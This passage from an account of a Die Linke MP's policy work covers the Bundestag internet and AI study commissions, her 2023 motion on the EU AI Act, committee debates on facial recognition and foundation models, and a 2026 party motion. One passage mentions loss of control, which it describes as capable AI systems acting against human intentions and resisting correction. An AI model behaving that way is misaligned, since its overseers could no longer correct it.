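The study commission that had backed open access was the Bundestag's commission on the internet and digital society, which met from 2010 to 2013. Wawzyniak was Die Linke's lead member on it. Her account in *Ein Netz für alle* (Wawzyniak, 2013) describes the party's positions and does not mention Sitte. She writes that in every working group Die Linke asked who owns the internet, whether poorer people can afford access to it, and what the internet can do for democracy.

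The party wanted the law to treat a computer as part of the minimum a person needs to live, so that creditors could not seize it. The party also wanted an obligation to provide broadband everywhere, since private companies had little reason to lay cables in thinly populated or poor areas. The commission did not adopt the proposal on computers, which appeared only in a dissenting opinion.

Everyone on the commission wanted to keep net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all data traffic alike, but the CDU/CSU and the FDP trusted the market to protect it while the opposition wanted a law. Shortly after the commission finished in April 2013, Deutsche Telekom announced tariffs with a data cap that would exempt its own services. Wawzyniak saw this as proof that the market would not protect neutrality. In 2015, an EU regulation required operators to treat traffic equally.

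Sitte blamed the commission's make-up for its mostly business-friendly recommendations. The governing parties had appointed many industry representatives, some of whom had several assistants. Die Linke's experts, Annette Mühlberg of the union ver.di and Constanze Kurz of the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, had no staff. Sitte also saw successes, including the recommendation on open access, which came very close to her party's view.

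Sitte's ideas about public digital infrastructure are most concrete in the November 2011 motion. She and her colleagues asked for a federal programme to build and connect databases, archives and open access journals run by universities and research institutes. A free right to republish is of limited use if researchers have nowhere suitable to put the text, and public archives would also make universities less dependent on the large publishers. In August 2019 she extended the principle beyond research as second signatory of *Öffentliches Geld* (Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2019), which called for publicly funded data and works to be free for anyone to use.

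Part of what the 2011 programme proposed has since happened. In 2018, the federal government and the states agreed to finance a national research data infrastructure with up to 90 million euros a year. For journals, German research institutions mostly took a different approach, signing national contracts with Wiley, Springer Nature and later Elsevier. Under these contracts, authors publish open access and their institutions pay the publisher a fee per article.

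## Artificial intelligence: the study commission and the EU AI Act

On 28 June 2018 the Bundestag set up a study commission on artificial intelligence (AI), which the CDU/CSU, the SPD, the FDP and Die Linke had jointly proposed. A study commission advises parliament but does not draft laws. Members of parliament and outside experts sit on it and have equal votes on its report.

The commission presented its findings on 28 October 2020. René Röspel, who led its SPD members, wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that the report ran to just over 800 pages and that the commission's 38 politicians and experts had debated, analysed and sometimes argued for two years.

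### Health and media in the study commission

Six project groups did the detailed work. According to the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), Sitte sat in two of them, one on health (including care and sport) and one on media (including social networks and democracy). The computer scientist Katharina Zweig was her deputy in the media group.

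Despite her years in research policy, Sitte did not sit in the group on work, education and research. Jessica Tatti represented Die Linke there, with Florian Butollo as her deputy. Sitte's colleague Anke Domscheit-Berg chaired the group on the state, which examined AI in public administration and policing.

The research committee discussed the final report on 18 November 2020, with Sitte as Die Linke's rapporteur. The Bundestag's record of the meeting lists each group's position but not the speakers. Die Linke singled out two recommendations, one from each of Sitte's fields.

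The first concerned patient data, which medical AI needs in large quantities. The commission agreed on a graded release, under which patients would give their data to research voluntarily and could withdraw them later. It drew on the work of the Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body that had proposed sorting automated systems by the harm they could do. A later German law, from 2024, instead sends data from the electronic patient record to research unless the patient objects.

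The commission also wanted a law requiring media platforms, especially social networks, to open their data to researchers. At the same meeting, the CDU/CSU explained that better research was needed because the media group had found too little solid evidence on the effects of filter bubbles, in which users see mainly what confirms their views. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 introduced access to data for researchers on the largest platforms.

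Members who disagreed with the majority could add a dissenting opinion to the final report. Die Linke used one to reject processing learners' personal data for personalised AI analysis, and wanted AI to examine teaching materials and methods instead. The committee record attributes this dissent to Die Linke as a whole and does not show whether Sitte signed it. Die Linke also admitted that its members had not yet agreed on the use of AI tools in education.

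The objection to using personal data conflicts with individual support for pupils, which the project group on education saw as one of AI's main benefits, according to the Bundestag's summary of its work. A program that adapts exercises to a pupil's mistakes has to record those mistakes. But a detailed record of them can also be used to grade or monitor the child, and pupils who must attend school can hardly refuse.

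### Research for social purposes

The committee was also considering a motion by the AfD for a central AI campus, modelled on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and preferably in southern or south-western Germany. The AfD argued that Germany was falling behind the United States and China because its funding was scattered.

Die Linke agreed with the commission that AI research needed more public money, but rejected the campus. It objected that the picture of Germany competing alone left out a European approach. It preferred decentralised funding organised around social problems, with specialised centres for particular applications where useful. It also called for more research on how AI fits into society, better ethics training for students, and a fund for social innovation, which the commission had recommended as well.

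All the other groups voted against the AfD's motion, for different reasons. The Greens had written a dissenting opinion on research because the commission had never set up a separate project group for it. The FDP complained that the report used the word "risk" twice as often as "opportunity". Sitte later met the same complaint when she turned to regulation.

### The motion on the EU AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The member states' governments agreed their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The three institutions were then about to settle the text in final negotiations, known as the trilogue.

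Eight days later, Sitte was the first signatory of a motion titled *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues, 2023). It asked the Bundestag to adopt a formal position under Article 23 of the constitution. The government must take such a position into account when it negotiates in Brussels, so the motion could have carried more weight than an ordinary appeal to the government if it had passed.

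The Act sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices. It permits high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or marking exams, if the provider meets requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. It requires only transparency for chatbots and some other systems, and adds no requirements for most remaining software. Foundation models, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT, fitted badly into this scheme because a single model can serve almost any purpose.

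Sitte and her co-signatories argued that the technology had changed since the first draft, as generative AI had entered everyday life within months. They concluded from expert hearings, which Die Linke had helped to initiate, that the providers of these systems were technically best placed to comply with strict rules. They also warned of discrimination against children, disabled and elderly people, migrants without permanent residence and people on benefits.

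They also complained in the motion that federal bodies themselves used AI without regulation and without applying the study commission's recommendations for the public sector. The government's answers to Die Linke's written questions in two successive years had shown that this use was already extensive.

The motion made eleven demands for the trilogue, shown here beside the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

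| Demand in Sitte's motion | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| An authority checks every high-risk system before it goes on the market | Most providers of high-risk systems carry out the check themselves |
| No differences in risk assessment within the high-risk class | Listed systems can escape the class if they pose no significant risk |
| Foundation and general-purpose models count as high-risk | Separate duties for general-purpose models, stricter for the most capable |
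| Clear labels on all AI-generated content that is public or not purely private | Labelling duties with exceptions, for example for texts under human editorial responsibility |
| Responsibility lies fixed with either the provider or the deployer | Duties for both, which can shift if a deployer substantially changes a system |
| Time limits on all regulatory sandboxes and real-world tests | Time limits on both, with extensions |
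| No biometric identification or categorisation in public spaces and no emotion recognition, without exception | Partial bans, with exceptions for the police among others |
| No research exemption for systems open to the public or to outside users | Exemption for systems built and used solely for research |
| Adoption of the European Parliament's climate and sustainability demands | Energy reporting for general-purpose models, mostly voluntary measures otherwise |
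| Right to human review, an explanation and access to the personal data used | Right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions |
| No AI for assessing pupils' behaviour or performance, covertly influencing elections or predicting crime | Pupil assessment and election influence mostly high-risk; a ban on crime prediction based solely on profiling |

The motion went further on schools than the dissenting opinion of 2020, which had concerned learners' personal data. The motion would have banned any AI that affected the assessment of pupils of compulsory school age.

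Five more demands concerned policy in Germany. The government was to review the 2021 copyright rules on the automated analysis of texts and data. Artists and authors needed a practical, uniform and machine-readable way to refuse such analysis of their work for non-scientific purposes. The government was to name a supervisory authority and give it enough money to check high-risk systems in advance.

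Staff in public institutions, including schools and universities, were to receive training on what AI could and could not do. Qualified people would assign every AI system in the federal administration to a risk class, an independent body would review it each year, and a public register would list it. The government was also to press for the bodies that write technical standards for AI to be more transparent, and for researchers, civil society and under-represented groups to have a guaranteed say. Companies can use these standards to show that they comply with the Act.

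### Facial recognition and foundation models in committee

Sitte presented the motion to the digital committee on 8 November 2023. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) records her accusing the government of representing the internal market very well in Brussels, but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less well. Her main example was facial recognition in recorded video. The coalition had agreed to rule out biometric surveillance in public spaces, but was now open to identifying people afterwards from recordings. Sitte called this permission "through the back door" and said it invited blanket surveillance.

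She asked the government whether it supported retrospective recognition, whether it considered the criticism by nearly 30 civil society organisations groundless, and at what point legal responsibility for a system like ChatGPT passed from the provider to the user. Her three minutes were then over. In the research committee, which she came from, a group used that time for a statement, but in the digital committee the three minutes had to cover the answers too.

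The chair gave the government two minutes at the end. Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, said the government still wanted to exclude real-time identification in public. It was less categorical about retrospective identification, which could help to evaluate evidence, and had not settled its position. She did not answer the question about responsibility.

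A week later, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Domscheit-Berg pressed the same point by asking whether "retrospective" meant a minute later, half an hour later or the next day. A justice ministry official replied that the difference lay in the purpose, since investigators would search a finished recording for a particular person and not identify everyone in view. Domscheit-Berg countered that cameras could store everything in case the police later wanted to find one demonstrator, and that the search would then analyse all the others. Her objection exposes a weakness in the distinction, because a rule about when the police may search does not by itself limit how much they record, and finding one face means comparing it with many.

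Most of the criticism of Sitte's motion concerned foundation models. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU said it made no sense to put them all in the high-risk class, because the risk depended on the application. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP predicted that Europe would no longer be able to develop such models and called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology. Tabea Rößner of the Greens shared several of Sitte's aims, including a public register and bans on facial and emotion recognition, but wanted a more flexible rule for foundation models.

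Kemmer read the Act correctly, since it was built around how AI is used. But a company that builds a product on someone else's model often cannot inspect the training data or correct a fault in the model. Sitte's proposal would have placed duties on the model's developer, which could do both. The EU eventually did this through separate rules for general-purpose models, so it did not have to regulate every model like a system for selecting job applicants.

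Kemmer also objected to equal treatment within the high-risk class, saying it would put an application in the same category regardless of context. However, the motion's equal-treatment wording applied only to systems already in that class. Her objection to a complete ban on emotion recognition was stronger. She cited a project in southern Germany that used the technology with autistic children, and the motion made no exception for medical uses.

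Parsa Marvi of the SPD supported the demands on transparency, labelling, training and participation in standard-setting. He wanted stronger copyright rules than Sitte had proposed, with disclosure of protected works in training data. He thought it was too early to name an authority because the Act was not yet final. The AfD rejected the motion as overregulation that would burden small firms and start-ups.

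According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), every other group voted to recommend rejection, and the legal affairs committee also recommended rejection that day. The decisive round of the trilogue opened on 6 December, the day Die Linke's parliamentary group dissolved.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, as part of a package known as the AI omnibus.

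Germany was late in arranging supervision. In October 2025, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues pointed out in *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung* that the government should have published details of the competent authorities by 2 August. Marvi was right that nobody could design the authority exactly in 2023, but the delay gives some support to Sitte's wish to start early.

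### Public computing power

Sitte returned to AI research on 15 May 2024, at a research committee hearing on a CDU/CSU motion to strengthen AI as a key technology. She was rapporteur for Die Linke, which by then no longer had full group status. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024) records her asking how Europe could avoid dependence on Chinese or American developments. She cited an expert report for the government that stressed the importance of European open-source foundation models, which others can use and adapt, and said they needed political support.

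Jörg Bienert, president of the German AI association, replied that the research and the plans existed. His side had given the economics ministry a 260-page concept for a computing centre and open models more than a year earlier. The ministry had judged it positively but had no money for it.

Sitte then raised the idea of a European AI centre like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. It would provide separate computing capacity, mainly for public research but also for companies and start-ups. Otherwise, large models would compete with other research for time on the supercomputer in Jülich. To those who called this too expensive, she pointed out that the state was giving almost 10 billion euros to a single company in Magdeburg, the chipmaker Intel, which later abandoned its planned factory there. She said she did not oppose the subsidy, but questioned why the state could afford it and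 not the AI centre.

Wolfgang Nagel of TU Dresden doubted that size would remain the main issue. He expected researchers to download large open models and refine them with specialised knowledge, for which medium-sized computers would be enough. He recommended combining AI with the national research data infrastructure, where Germany already had an advantage.

Her interest in open European models is hard to reconcile with her motion of the previous year, under which a university that released a foundation model to the public would have lost the research exemption. The model would have counted as high-risk and needed an authority's approval first. A well-funded public centre might have managed this, but small research teams would have struggled.

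### The risks she named and Die Linke's motion of 2026

In the motion and the committee debate, Sitte raised concerns about discrimination, surveillance, opaque decisions, hidden political influence and damage to the climate. She said little about work, apart from training for public employees. She addressed concentrated ownership indirectly, by discussing Europe's dependence on foreign developers and the lack of public computing power.

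The motion does not deal with loss of control over advanced AI, the danger that very capable systems could act against human intentions and resist correction. The subject was topical because governments had met in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss grave risks from the most powerful models. On 8 November Sitte said she would leave her question about the summit's declaration until the following week. At the following week's meeting, Domscheit-Berg spoke for Die Linke and used her questions to ask about facial recognition. There is no known statement by Sitte on loss of control.

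Die Linke's next broad motion on AI came on 17 March 2026, a year after Sitte left the Bundestag. *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026) kept her demands for risk assessments and a public register of federal AI systems, for wider labelling and for a properly staffed authority. Three of her co-signatories from 2023, Clara Bünger, Nicole Gohlke and Sören Pellmann, signed it too. Discrimination remained central, now with the example of Dutch authorities that wrongly reclaimed benefits from people whose names did not seem Dutch.

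The new motion dealt with work at much greater length. It called for a ban on AI that monitors employees or assigns tasks according to their behaviour, and for fair pay for the people, often in poorer countries, who label training data. On copyright, Sitte had wanted to make it easier for artists and authors to object, whereas the new motion required companies to obtain permission and pay before using protected works to train generative AI.

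The contrast is sharpest on computing power. In 2024 Sitte had asked how the state could provide more of it. In 2026 Die Linke wanted to limit new AI data centres where possible, citing their environmental costs and a speculative bubble, and criticised a plan to support an AI "gigafactory" with 800 million euros of public money. It also wanted the administration to use as little generative AI as possible. Sitte's demand to class foundation models as high-risk and the complete ban on biometric identification in public were gone. Loss of control did not appear in this motion either.

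The digital committee recommended rejecting the motion on 10 June 2026. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted against the motion, and the CDU/CSU thanked the government for supporting the omnibus. This time the Greens voted with Die Linke, because they considered the dangers real, although they found the motion too focused on risks. In 2023 they had been in government and had objected mainly to the rule on foundation models, but neither obstacle remained by 2026.
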